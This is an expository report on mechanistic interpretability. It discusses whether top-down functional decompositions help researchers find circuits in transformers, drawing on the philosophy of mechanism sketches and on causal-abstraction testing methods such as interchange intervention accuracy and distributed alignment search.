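# Top-down functional decompositions as guides to circuits in neural networks

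## What a functional decomposition is, and what a circuit is

A functional decomposition breaks something a system can do into simpler steps and shows which steps feed into which, usually in a flowchart. Engineers make decompositions before building a device, and psychologists make them for minds that already exist. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks, researchers use functional decompositions as guesses about how a network gets from its input to its output. A decomposition doesn't specify which parts of the network carry out each step. Researchers disagree about whether starting with one helps them find those parts or makes them more likely to see structure that isn't there.

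Someone has to guess at a network's computation because nobody wrote it. Developers design a training procedure, which sets the network's parameters. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out that one could write out a language model in full as a giant composite function, but that the formula would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. An explanation needs a coarser description of the computation, and a functional decomposition is a proposal for one.

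### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every possible next token. At each position it keeps a vector of $d$ numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token there and changes as it passes through a stack of layers. These numbers are activations, which the network computes for each input, whereas its weights stay fixed after training.

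A layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with $h_{\ell-1}$ for the activations that enter layer $\ell$,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(This leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Unrolling the recursion gives

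$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\bigl(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\bigr).$$

The running total is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and at any depth it equals the original encoding plus everything the layers so far have added. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can delete one term, or swap it for its value on a different input (an interchange intervention), and observe the effects downstream.

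The attention part of a layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and heads are what moves information from one position to another. Each head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position. How well the query at one position matches the key at another sets a weight,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^{\top}K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

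where the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds to each position a mix of the values from elsewhere in the text, in proportion to those weights. The MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron) treats each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and the numbers that come out of $\sigma$ are the layer's neurons.

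A single neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, so interpretability researchers now use a different unit, the feature. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects behaviour connected with it. The simplest candidate is a direction $\phi$. The projection $\phi^{\top}h$ then measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation $h$, which is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i$. This linear description works in some settings and fails in others. Even when it works, a direction that steers the model towards a concept may be only one of several places where the model represents it.

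The superposition hypothesis adds that networks represent many more features than they have dimensions. A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that the number that fit grows exponentially with $d$ if the directions can overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference between features, which stays low as long as few of them are active together. The evidence for the hypothesis is only suggestive. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though there were no more features than neurons.

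A step in a functional decomposition may have no neuron or attention head dedicated to it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads, like neurons, perform multiple functions, and that some representations might span several layers.

### Circuits

We can draw a network's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of this graph's nodes and edges that researchers claim produces a given behaviour.

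The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Take the prompt "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where the right next token is "ley". At every position, an attention head in an earlier layer copies the identity of the preceding token into a reserved part of the residual stream, so the position holding "ley" also records that "Durs" came just before. At the final "Durs", the query of a head in a later layer matches that record, so the head attends to the position of "ley" and writes "ley" into the stream as the prediction. Millière and Buckner stress that the procedure is the same whatever the tokens are, so it does not depend on memorised word pairs.

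A claim like this combines a list of components with an account of what each one does (store the preceding token, match it, copy what followed). That account is already a small functional decomposition, and a researcher can get it wrong even when the list is right.

Both halves depend on choices the researcher makes before any experiment. The first is how fine-grained the nodes are. Davies and Khakzar warn that an analysis built only from attention heads will miss whatever the MLPs contribute. The second is what counts as the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers looking for the circuit behind a whole capability in practice define the capability by a dataset of prompts, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on them. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the model uses the same mechanism for every prompt.

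### Capacities, functions and levels

A capacity is something a system can do, stated as a mapping from inputs to outputs. For example, a language model with the relevant capacity completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". One could decompose this capacity into collecting the names, finding the one that occurs twice, and giving the other. These steps seem sensible, but a particular model may not use them. In this report, a functional sketch is a decomposition proposed as a hypothesis about a particular network.

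The idea has roots in philosophy. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that naming a part's function explains what the containing system can do, rather than why the part is there, which was the usual view at the time. On his account, a capacity is analysed into other capacities that amount to the original when they are exercised in an organised way that a program or flow chart could specify. His example is an assembly line, which can make the product because each station can do its own task and the tasks happen in the right order. Such an analysis explains most when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind from it, so that the explanation lies in how they are organised. Analysing circulatory noise into the sounds made by each part of the circulatory system is accurate but explains very little.

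In Cummins's second example, someone who doesn't know how to cook bakes a cake by following a recipe, each step of which needs no special skill. The recipe correctly describes how the cake gets made, but the capacity to perform each step belongs to the whole cook rather than to a separate part of the cook. So a correct functional analysis does not by itself imply that each step has its own part. Looking for a circuit behind each box in a decomposition is a bet that the network is more like the assembly line than the cook. Cummins also describes the psychologist John Watson's analysis of maze-running as a chain of conditioned responses, each triggered by the previous response or its effects, which "proved to be of limited value".

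The neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis are the other common reference point. As Davies and Khakzar set them out, the level of computational theory describes a system's goal as a transformation from inputs to outputs. The level of representations and algorithms covers how the system represents those inputs and outputs and the procedure that turns one into the other. The level of implementation covers how a physical or software medium carries out the procedure. In these terms, a capacity sits at the computational level, a functional sketch is a hypothesis at the algorithmic level, and the list of components in a circuit describes the implementation. Interpretability researchers disagree about which level their field works at. Millière and Buckner say that it targets the algorithmic level, while the review *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) places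 much of the work so far at the level of implementation. Probably both are right about different papers, since some identify which heads matter and others explain what those heads compute.

### Two flowcharts with the same outputs

We can't always tell which algorithm a network uses from its inputs and outputs. Suppose the task is to decide whether a list of $n$ numbers, each between 1 and $n$, contains every number from 1 to $n$ exactly once. For $n=3$, the list [3, 1, 2] does and [1, 2, 2] does not. One flowchart sorts the list and checks whether the result is 1, 2, 3. Another looks for a repeated number and answers "yes" if there is none, which is correct because three different numbers chosen from 1, 2 and 3 must include each of them. The two flowcharts give the same answer for every list, but their intermediate steps differ because only the first produces a sorted list.

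Sun and Toneva (2026) built this case with real transformers in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They hand-coded six algorithms for lists of ten numbers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 models scored 96% or better on the task. They then compared the models' internal activations, using a score that is near 1 when the comparison cannot separate two algorithms and near 0 when it always can. The score averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the activations contained information about the algorithm that was missing from the outputs. These algorithms were put in by design, and a trained network may not contain anything as clean.

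### Top-down and bottom-up search

Sun and Toneva divide interpretability work into two tasks: isolating the part of the network that drives a behaviour and assigning an algorithm to it. In a top-down search, the researcher writes down candidate algorithms and then tries to align each one with the network. In a bottom-up search, the researcher first isolates components or features and then asks what they do together. Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguish identifying the roles of network components from identifying network components for given roles.

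Software can do much of the aligning in a top-down search, but Sun and Toneva call how candidates are proposed "highly ad hoc", and candidates are hard to write down at all for a task as broad as predicting the next word of arbitrary text. A bottom-up search on the same task may return the entire model as important. Even when it returns a small circuit, people still have to work out by hand what the circuit means.

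Davies and Khakzar wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, every circuit identified in a real-world language model had required a full algorithmic description in advance. This is no longer a fair summary, because Barez and colleagues describe a line of work that automatically breaks the MLP outputs for a single prompt into features and then traces how these features lead to the prediction.

Papers use "top-down" and "bottom-up" inconsistently, which can mislead readers. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) calls all circuit work "bottom-up" and reserves "top-down" for representation engineering, which finds and adjusts directions that represent whole concepts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls every mechanistic method top-down. The sense that matters for functional sketches comes from cognitive neuroscience. Researchers in that field have long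 debated whether to study neural mechanisms before or after decomposing the behaviour, as Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues recount in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024).

### What is in dispute

The reasons for drawing the sketch first are largely practical. A network has too many subgraphs to test them all, and a sketch gives the researcher something specific to look for. The researcher can also use it to make predictions. If a model finds the repeated name in a separate step, then overwriting the result of that step should change the model's answer in a predictable way. A component found like this also comes with a proposed role, whereas a bottom-up search can end in a list of heads that still need explaining.

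A person chooses the steps in a functional decomposition, and the network may not use them. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape. They also mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform. Its investigators understood this strategy only in retrospect, and it is hard to imagine anyone proposing it in advance. A single decomposition also assumes a single mechanism, but Davies and Khakzar cite experiments in which one model seemed to run two algorithms for a task at once.

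A wrong decomposition may also pass the tests used to check it. Davies and Khakzar report that, in some cases, knocking out a randomised circuit had an effect similar to knocking out the circuit that researchers had carefully matched to the behaviour. Sun and Toneva regard alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for the model to implement it.

Few researchers work purely top-down or bottom-up, since even a bottom-up study begins with someone choosing a behaviour to examine. The open question is whether proposing a decomposition before looking inside the network raises the chance of finding the real circuit more than it raises the chance of accepting a false one. A proof can establish how strongly passing a test supports a decomposition, but only a network whose algorithm is already known can show whether a wrong decomposition gets caught. Neither shows how often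 the decompositions people propose fit the language models in actual use.

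## Arguments for and against starting from a functional sketch

Long before anyone drew a functional decomposition of a language model, philosophers debated what a flowchart of the mind explains when nobody can say which parts of the brain carry out its steps. An interpretability researcher faces the same question when she can't match a sensible flowchart to anything in a network. Suppose she is testing the flowchart for the sentence about John and Mary (collect the names, find the repeated one, give the other). The model answers correctly, but no head, neuron or layer seems to find the repeated name. The flowchart may be false. It may also be true, but with steps that don't line up with the model's individual parts, or she may have looked for the wrong sort of part. Conceptual argument can show what would follow from each possibility, but not how often each one occurs.

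### Whether every box needs a part

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a functional analysis (their term for functional decomposition) describes a mechanism but omits some of its structure. It becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone supplies what is missing. Until then it is a mechanism sketch, with gaps or filler words such as "process" and "regulate" where the parts and their activities should be. Most philosophers of psychology treated functional analysis as a separate kind of explanation, which a psychologist could complete without any neuroscience. Piccinini rejects that view in *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post announcing a draft of their paper.

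The two flowcharts for checking a list of numbers always give the same answers, which shows why someone might insist that a flowchart's boxes correspond to parts of the system. Craver (2007), quoted in Weiskopf's *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011), wrote more generally that if the boxes and arrows correspond to no components and activities, the diagram either redescribes the behaviour or shows one way a system could possibly produce it.

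If nothing in the network fills a box in the researcher's flowchart, that counts against the flowchart. But Piccinini and Craver say a component need not be "neatly localizable", and that any configuration of structural properties might count if researchers can detect it robustly. By that standard, a direction spread over a thousand neurons could be the component that finds the repeated name, so checking heads and neurons one at a time does not show that the box is empty.

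Weiskopf denies that the parts of a good model must match physical parts of the system. One of his examples is John Hummel and Irving Biederman's 1992 model of object recognition. It extracts edges from a line drawing, finds corners, axes of symmetry and filled regions, assembles these into simple solids such as cones and cylinders, and uses the arrangement of the solids to identify the object. The visual cortex also works through a hierarchy of increasingly complex features, but it may not have a separate region for each stage of the model. Weiskopf argues that this refutes the model only if one assumes that its stages were meant to be regions. He uses the term "functional abstraction" for dividing a system by what it does, across the boundaries of its physical parts.

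Some elements of the same model couldn't match anything in the brain. Hummel and Biederman needed distant cells to fire in step, so they connected them with infinitely fast links. No brain contains such links and nobody expects to find them, so they differ from a component whose details have yet to be filled in. Yet distant brain regions do seem to synchronise, and the links stand in for whatever achieves this. Weiskopf also describes a model of sentence comprehension in which a single quantity called "activation" stands for a set of resources, including neurotransmitter function and the connections within brain regions.

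Weiskopf thinks a model explains a system if it lets people manipulate the system and answer questions about what would happen if things were different. A flowchart that merely produces the right outputs doesn't qualify. Several models of how people sort objects into categories include an attentional gate, which makes some features count for more than others. The gate may have no location, but psychologists can change its effects by rewarding correct answers or adding distractions, and can detect them in several independent ways. Craver himself includes these among his tests for a real part. Weiskopf adds that calling all imperfect models "sketches" hides the difference between incomplete models and false ones.

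Our researcher could therefore keep her flowchart without finding a part for every box, but she would need evidence that a step without a part is real. Such evidence is hard to get. A psychologist can disrupt attention without knowing where it is in the brain, but our researcher can't overwrite the result of "find the repeated name" without knowing where in the activations to write the new one. She can still change the prompt, but many different flowcharts predict the same responses to changed prompts. Weiskopf's position therefore probably defends a flowchart of a neural network less well than one of the mind, even though he cites trained networks as systems whose subfunctions may belong to no separate part.

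Weiskopf and Piccinini continued the argument in the comments on Weiskopf's later post, *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*. Piccinini answered that many mechanistic models ignore where things are, and that this only makes them sketchier. Weiskopf replied that if a part can be spread out and irregular, calling an explanation mechanistic conveys almost no information. Another commenter wondered whether the dispute was partly about words, since both men rely on robust detection to decide what is real. That seems right for interpretability, because both would have the researcher look for something she can detect in more than one way, and they would disagree mainly over what to call it.

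Another commenter worried that if modellers can decide which aspects of a phenomenon their model has to explain, they can protect it from every rival by declaring awkward evidence irrelevant. The same temptation exists in circuit research, where the person who proposes the flowchart often also chooses the prompts used to test it.

### Looking for a relation instead of a place

*Box-and-arrow explanations need not be more abstract than neuroscientific mechanism descriptions* (2014) agrees with Piccinini and Craver that flowcharts describe mechanisms, but doubts that they are sketches. Its argument draws on an account of movement that Daniel Wolpert and colleagues published in 1998. People can't steer a movement by sensory feedback alone, because the feedback arrives too late. The account therefore has two boxes that produce commands to the muscles. A "feedback controller" uses the error between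 the intended and the actual path, while an "inverse model" uses the intended path alone, as when someone walks through their own house in the dark. Errors train the inverse model.

Wolpert and colleagues proposed that, for eye movements that follow a moving scene, the inverse model sits mainly in one region of the cerebellum. This model turns an intended path into a command, so they needed to find neural activity that represents the path and other activity that depends on it and drives the eye. Certain output cells of the cerebellum fire in correlation with eye movements, but the cells that feed into it from visual areas do not, which suggested that these input cells might carry the intended path. The 2014 paper describes this evidence as interesting but "far from decisive". Several brain areas in the account also had no obvious counterpart among the boxes of the functional sketch.

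The paper objects to the word "sketch" by distinguishing between translating a flowchart and decomposing it. Replacing the label "inverse model" with the name of a brain region only translates the box. It identifies where something happens, which may make new experiments possible, but explaining how it happens requires splitting the box into smaller steps. A purely neural description can also leave out what each signal represents, which the flowchart includes. Because each description omits details that the other provides, the paper finds no reason to treat the flowchart as the incomplete one.

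A table that assigns attention heads to the boxes in a functional sketch shows which heads matter for each step. This is useful to someone who wants to edit the model, but it doesn't explain how the heads carry out the step.

Our researcher can therefore ask whether any quantity in the activations depends on which name occurs twice, regardless of the names and their positions, and whether the output depends on that quantity. If there is no such quantity, her flowchart is wrong. This is a better question than which head finds the repeated name, because the flowchart could be correct even if no single head does that. However, the test works only for boxes that specify a relation. A box labelled "understand the sentence" specifies none, so no finding could count against it.

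### Steps that the task requires and steps that someone guessed

*Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025), the latest contribution to the philosophers' debate, begins by defending Piccinini and Craver within limits. It discusses an experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. Participants saw a list of numbers, waited, saw a test number and pulled one of two levers to indicate whether it had been on the list. They took equally long whether or not the number had been on the list. People who stopped at the first match would have been faster when there was one, so Sternberg concluded that participants checked the whole list every time.

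This explanation doesn't mention the brain, and Rumana accepts that it doesn't need to. It explains only why the response took this long rather than longer, and one fact about the order of steps is enough for that. She also concedes that a flowchart can support generalisations across systems whose parts differ. She thinks the sketch argument holds for a complete account of a single response, which has to include every part and step that made a difference to it.

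She then asks what makes a response correct. In Sternberg's experiment, the ink marks stand for digits, the digits denote numbers, the test number is or is not on the list, and the instructions determine which lever expresses which answer. All of this is outside the participant, but the flowchart of the participant's mind follows the same chain: encode the marks, represent the numbers, work out whether the test number was on the list, reach a verdict, and pull a lever. In Rumana's terms, each mental step "registers" a link in the task.

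Her formal version starts from a homomorphism, a map that preserves structure. If $\bullet$ combines elements of the task and $*$ combines elements of the mechanism, then

$$f(x \bullet y) = f(x) * f(y),$$

so combining two elements and then mapping the result gives the same answer as mapping them first and then combining. This is a weak condition, because two chains of five steps can satisfy it simply by having the same length. Rumana therefore also requires each link to map to the step that registers it. Even then the map runs only from the task to the mechanism. Checking the whole list and stopping at the first match both fit the task, and Sternberg needed response times to choose between them.

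Rumana concludes that if tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them, functional analysis describes a fit between the two and is more than a sketch of the mechanism. A sceptic can reply that the task is just whatever the mechanism does or evolved to do, and she accepts that the sketch argument would then hold. She also leaves "registration" partly unexplained.

Her one-way map is useful whatever one thinks of the metaphysics, because it separates boxes that the task requires from boxes that represent guesses about the model's method. In the example with John and Mary, the right answer depends on which name is repeated, so a model that answers correctly over varied prompts must be sensitive to this somehow. If the researcher finds no trace of that sensitivity, she should suspect her search or her prompts. Perhaps the right answer was always the second name mentioned, and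 the model learned only that. The claim that the model first collects all the names is a guess about method, so a thorough search that finds nothing like it is decent evidence that the guess was wrong.

### A sketch of how a model recalls facts

The fullest argument for using sketches on neural networks is in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, where Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies locate a component that affects the output without specifying how it works. They ask for descriptions at four linked levels, three of them close to Marr's. The fourth, between the algorithm and the implementation, covers primitives, the basic operations that the algorithm relies on and that the network can plausibly carry out. Findings at any level can force changes to the descriptions at the others.

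Their worked example is the recall of facts. They define a fact as a triple $(S, R, A)$ of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). The problem is to take an incomplete triple $(S, R, \bot)$, where $\bot$ marks the gap, and fill the gap so that the result belongs to a given set of facts. The candidate algorithm is

$$H_s = \mathrm{Boost}(S), \qquad H_{s,r} = \mathrm{Boost}(S,R), \qquad H_r = \mathrm{Boost}(R),$$

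$$H = \mathrm{Combine}(H_s, H_{s,r}, H_r), \qquad A = \mathrm{Max}(H).$$

Each $\mathrm{Boost}$ step gives every word in the vocabulary a score, with higher scores for words associated with its input. For example, with invented numbers, "France" might add 3 to "Paris" and 3 to "euro", while "capital" adds 2 to "Paris" and 2 to "Tokyo". If combining means adding, and we ignore the joint term $H_{s,r}$ for now, "Paris" gets 5, "euro" 3 and "Tokyo" 2, so the last step picks "Paris".

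Vilas and colleagues propose that the primitive behind $\mathrm{Boost}$ is a key-value memory, in which each key vector detects a pattern in the input and its paired value vector supplies the information that goes with it. An MLP layer could implement this, with keys in its first weight matrix and values in its second. The proposal now makes testable predictions. Some keys in the middle layers should respond strongly at the tokens that name the subject, and their paired values should push the output towards the subject's attributes.

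The sketch should also account for failures. A model may miss a fact because it never learned it or because the prompt was badly worded, and Vilas and colleagues expect a good proposal to distinguish these causes. On their sketch, the right attribute would presumably get no boost if the model never learned the fact. If the prompt was badly worded, the boost from the subject might be present but the boost from the relation missing.

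They take their standard for checking all this from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. For interpretability, they ask how likely a method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent when it is. The predictions should differ from those for an untrained network and from those of any other plausible mechanism. Researchers should also try their methods on systems whose design they already know, as two neuroscientists did when they applied their field's tools to a microprocessor.

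The factual-recall sketch wouldn't easily pass such a test in its present form, because the joint term $H_{s,r}$ allows very different mechanisms. A model that had memorised "France, capital" as a single entry could rely entirely on that term, while a model that combined two independent associations could do without it, and both would fit the flowchart. A researcher would have to say how much each term contributes before an experiment could count against the sketch.

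Vilas and colleagues took the algorithm from earlier research into how language models recall facts, so the example also doesn't show a sketch coming first. Theirs is a position paper, and it doesn't test the algorithm experimentally. They also mention a study in which researchers located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model but could not edit the facts as this location led people to expect. They suggest that a step-by-step account would "perhaps" have given those layers a more accurate role. That is a reasonable conjecture, but nobody has tested it by drawing the sketch first.

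### Two cases from neuroscience

Vilas and colleagues also appeal to history. Neuroscientists had long known where the brain's speech-processing circuits are, but according to the paper, they understood what each structure does only after researchers had proposed a series of computational steps based on theory and experiment. The paper cites a 2007 account by Gregory Hickok and David Poeppel. Poeppel is also one of the interpretability paper's four authors, so he is partly judging his own work.

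Even if the verdict is fair, the case doesn't show that researchers should draw a functional sketch before looking for components, because here they found the locations first and the steps later. The case is good evidence that a list of locations doesn't explain a capacity. But it fits at least as well with a search that isolates components from the bottom up and then uses a sketch to interpret them.

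The other case, a failure, is the effort to map all of the brain's connections in a connectome. Researchers hoped that regularities in the wiring would eventually reveal how the brain produces its cognitive abilities. Vilas and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin's judgement that such approaches "overpromised and underdelivered", and they give two reasons. First, neural parts rarely correspond one to one with the steps of a cognitive capacity. Second, the researchers still relied on assumptions, because nobody can explore so large a space without deciding what to record and which operations to look for.

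The first of these reasons counts against sketches as much as maps. If parts and steps rarely correspond one to one, a researcher who starts from the steps will rarely find a single part that matches each. The comparison between brains and neural networks is also loose, since interpretability researchers can read every activation and repeat an intervention as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain. Vilas and colleagues write that proponents of both top-down and bottom-up approaches overstated their promises, and they recommend working from both directions at once.

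### Starting without a theory

Chris Olah, who helped shape mechanistic interpretability, has argued for studying models "without a priori theories". Vilas and colleagues describe this approach as breaking the network into the smallest possible elements, observing and perturbing them, and building up to an explanation of its behaviour. The appeal is that researchers don't have to guess the algorithm. Earlier top-down work looked for concepts that researchers had chosen in advance, and some of its findings misled them because a different mechanism could have produced the same observations.

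Sharkey and colleagues warn that a network may not use human concepts, as with the Fourier transform in modular addition. This is another reason to avoid guessing the algorithm. If the true algorithm isn't among the candidates, more careful testing will only eliminate them one by one, and a weak test may fail to rule out a wrong one.

Vilas and colleagues reply that a search without theories still involves assumptions, which are harder to examine because nobody has written them down. Researchers have to choose which elements to study, which conditions to perturb and which behaviours to count as responses, and then interpret the results. One such assumption was that single neurons stand for concepts, and work on superposition has since called it into question. Vilas and colleagues add that this kind of search works most easily in small networks and isn't guaranteed to carry over to large ones.

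This reply is correct, but assuming that neurons are the right unit is a much weaker commitment than assuming that a model collects names, compares them and discards the repeated one. Researchers also dropped the assumption about neurons when the evidence went against it. The human interpreter is the more serious problem for Olah's side. A person who looks at a set of features and writes a story about what they do is also drawing a functional sketch, only later in the process, and can be just as attached to it.

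Sharkey and colleagues' argument also applies only to sketches taken from human intuition, not to sketches in general. Researchers could instead draw candidate sketches from a partial look at the network, or use software to generate many of them, and the differences between human and machine concepts would then matter less. Those differences can be measured task by task. The concepts may be close for recalling capitals, but they plainly were not for modular addition.

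### Whole systems

Some philosophers prefer not to choose an order. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), criticise explainable AI research for a divide-and-conquer approach that does not help people understand how a trained system works as a whole. They recommend the coordinated discovery strategies of the life sciences, in which researchers combine several methods to find out how a complex system is functionally organised. Vilas and colleagues recommend something similar. Both recommendations are limited as practical advice because a laboratory with one model and a few months still has to decide what to do first.

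In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems, and that researchers should not expect to explain their behaviour by reducing it to small mechanisms. They also recommend working from the top down, but by this they mean studying properties of the whole model, such as representations spread over many neurons, instead of reverse-engineering circuits. Citing them in support of functional sketches is therefore a misreading. If a model's behaviour can't be divided into a manageable number of steps that people can follow, sketching those steps is as hopeless as searching for them from the bottom up.

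Whether a network's parts match the steps in a functional sketch is an empirical question, and the answer may vary from one behaviour to the next. The philosophers can't answer it, because each of their positions allows that some sketches will match and others won't. Argument can't settle the disagreement between Olah and Vilas and colleagues either. Both sides think that people read structure into networks, but Olah worries more about the theories researchers bring with them, and Vilas and colleagues about the ones researchers don't notice they have brought. Vilas and colleagues ask how likely a method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent. Much depends on the answer for a search that starts from a sketch, and researchers have to measure it.

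## How a functional sketch is tested inside a network

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual way to test a functional sketch. The researcher writes the sketch as a causal model, proposes where in the network each variable sits, and swaps activations to see whether those places behave as the variables should. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this kind of top-down search "what-then-where".

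### From flowchart to score

A causal model is a precise flowchart in which each box is a variable with a rule for computing its value from the boxes that feed into it. If someone sets a variable by hand, it keeps that value and the model recomputes everything downstream. In the flowchart for John and Mary, the repeated name is "John" and the answer is "Mary". If someone sets the repeated name to "Mary", the answer must become "John".

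The mapping then ties a variable $V$ to a place $L$ in the network's activations, such as the residual stream at the last token after layer 9, or a single direction within it. Each test uses two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$:

1. Run the network on the source and save the activations at $L$.
2. Run it on the base, overwrite $L$ with the saved activations, and let the later layers continue.
3. Run the causal model on the base with $V$ set to the value it has on the source.
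4. Check whether the two outputs match.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matches over a set $P$ of such pairs:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)=A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\,\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ is the causal model, and the bracket equals 1 if their outputs match and 0 otherwise. The general version swaps several variables at once, each from its own source. Networks trained on hard tasks rarely score 100%, so researchers usually treat IIA as a measure of how closely the causal model approximates the network. IIA compares only final outputs, which causes most of the problems with the test.

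### Two ways to add three numbers

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Sketch A adds $a$ and $b$ first, then $c$. Sketch B adds $b$ and $c$ first, then $a$. As with the two flowcharts for checking a list, outputs alone can't distinguish the sketches.

Swapping the value at $L$ between inputs can distinguish the two sketches. Take the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), and suppose $L$ holds the intermediate sum. Under sketch A, the source supplies 4 + 5 = 9 and the base supplies $c=3$, so the network should output 12. Under sketch B, the source supplies 5 + 7 = 12 and the base supplies $a=1$, so it should output 13. If the network still outputs 6, the total doesn't depend on $L$.

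Some pairs do not distinguish the two sketches. In Geiger and colleagues' own illustration, the source is (4, 5, 6) and both sketches predict 12. This is harmless in an illustration but would waste a trial in an experiment. If primes mark the source digits, sketch A predicts $a'+b'+c$ and sketch B predicts $a+b'+c'$. These are equal exactly when $a'-c'=a-c$, which happens for 6.7% of pairs when all digits are random.

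Now suppose the researcher can see only whether the total is odd or even. The predictions then agree whenever the two differences are both odd or both even, which is half the time. The table gives the IIA of sketch A on random pairs, depending on what $L$ really holds.

| What $L$ holds | Output is the full total | Output is odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 100% | 100% |
| $b+c$ | 6.7% | 50% |
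| Nothing that affects the output | 6.7% | 50% |

A false sketch therefore scores 50% by chance when the output has two equally likely values. Many real tasks have such outputs, for example "true" or "false". An IIA of 90% is further from perfect than it sounds, because a mapping that works on only 80% of pairs and does no better than chance on the rest would also score 90%.

Geiger and colleagues count only what they call impactful pairs, for which the causal model predicts that the swap will change the output. This lowers the score of the idle location in the last row to zero, but it doesn't reliably distinguish sketch A from its rival, sketch B. Sketch B predicts the same switch for half of the pairs on which sketch A predicts a switch between odd and even. To separate the two, the researcher has to write down the rival sketch and choose pairs on which they disagree. On those pairs, a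 network that follows sketch B scores zero for sketch A, even with the coarse output.

Even well-chosen pairs would fail to rule out either sketch if the network kept $a$, $b$ and $c$ in three separate slots and added them all in the last step. If the researcher maps sketch A's intermediate sum to the first two slots together, every swap gives $a'+b'+c$, and sketch A scores 100%. If she maps sketch B's sum to the last two slots, sketch B also scores 100%. Yet neither sum exists in the network. To discover this, she has to swap the slots separately. Swapping the first slot alone would give $a'+b+c$, which couldn't happen if the first two slots together held only a finished sum.

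### Learning which direction carries a variable

A researcher who maps variables to whole neurons may reject a correct sketch. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, a two-neuron network that takes two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Both neurons mix the inputs. The first holds $0.94p-0.34q$, the second holds $0.34p+0.94q$, and the network outputs "true" when their values add up to more than 1.8.

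The sketch has one variable for $p$ and one for $q$, but the two neurons hold these values rotated by 20 degrees, so the obvious mapping of one neuron to each variable fails. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), swapping in $p=1$ should make the output "true". Under the obvious mapping, the first neuron takes the value 0.60 from the source while the second stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too small. If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "true". With this mapping the sketch scores 100%.

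Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations at the chosen place on the base and the source, and let $R$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length one. The swap is

$$h = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s-h_b),$$

which replaces the part of the base activation that lies along those $k$ directions and leaves the rest alone. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's outputs after the swap match the causal model's predictions as often as possible. The network's own weights stay frozen. (Interchange intervention training, from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), changes the weights instead, to make a network follow a given causal model.) The researcher still chooses the layer and the number of directions, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that number as well.

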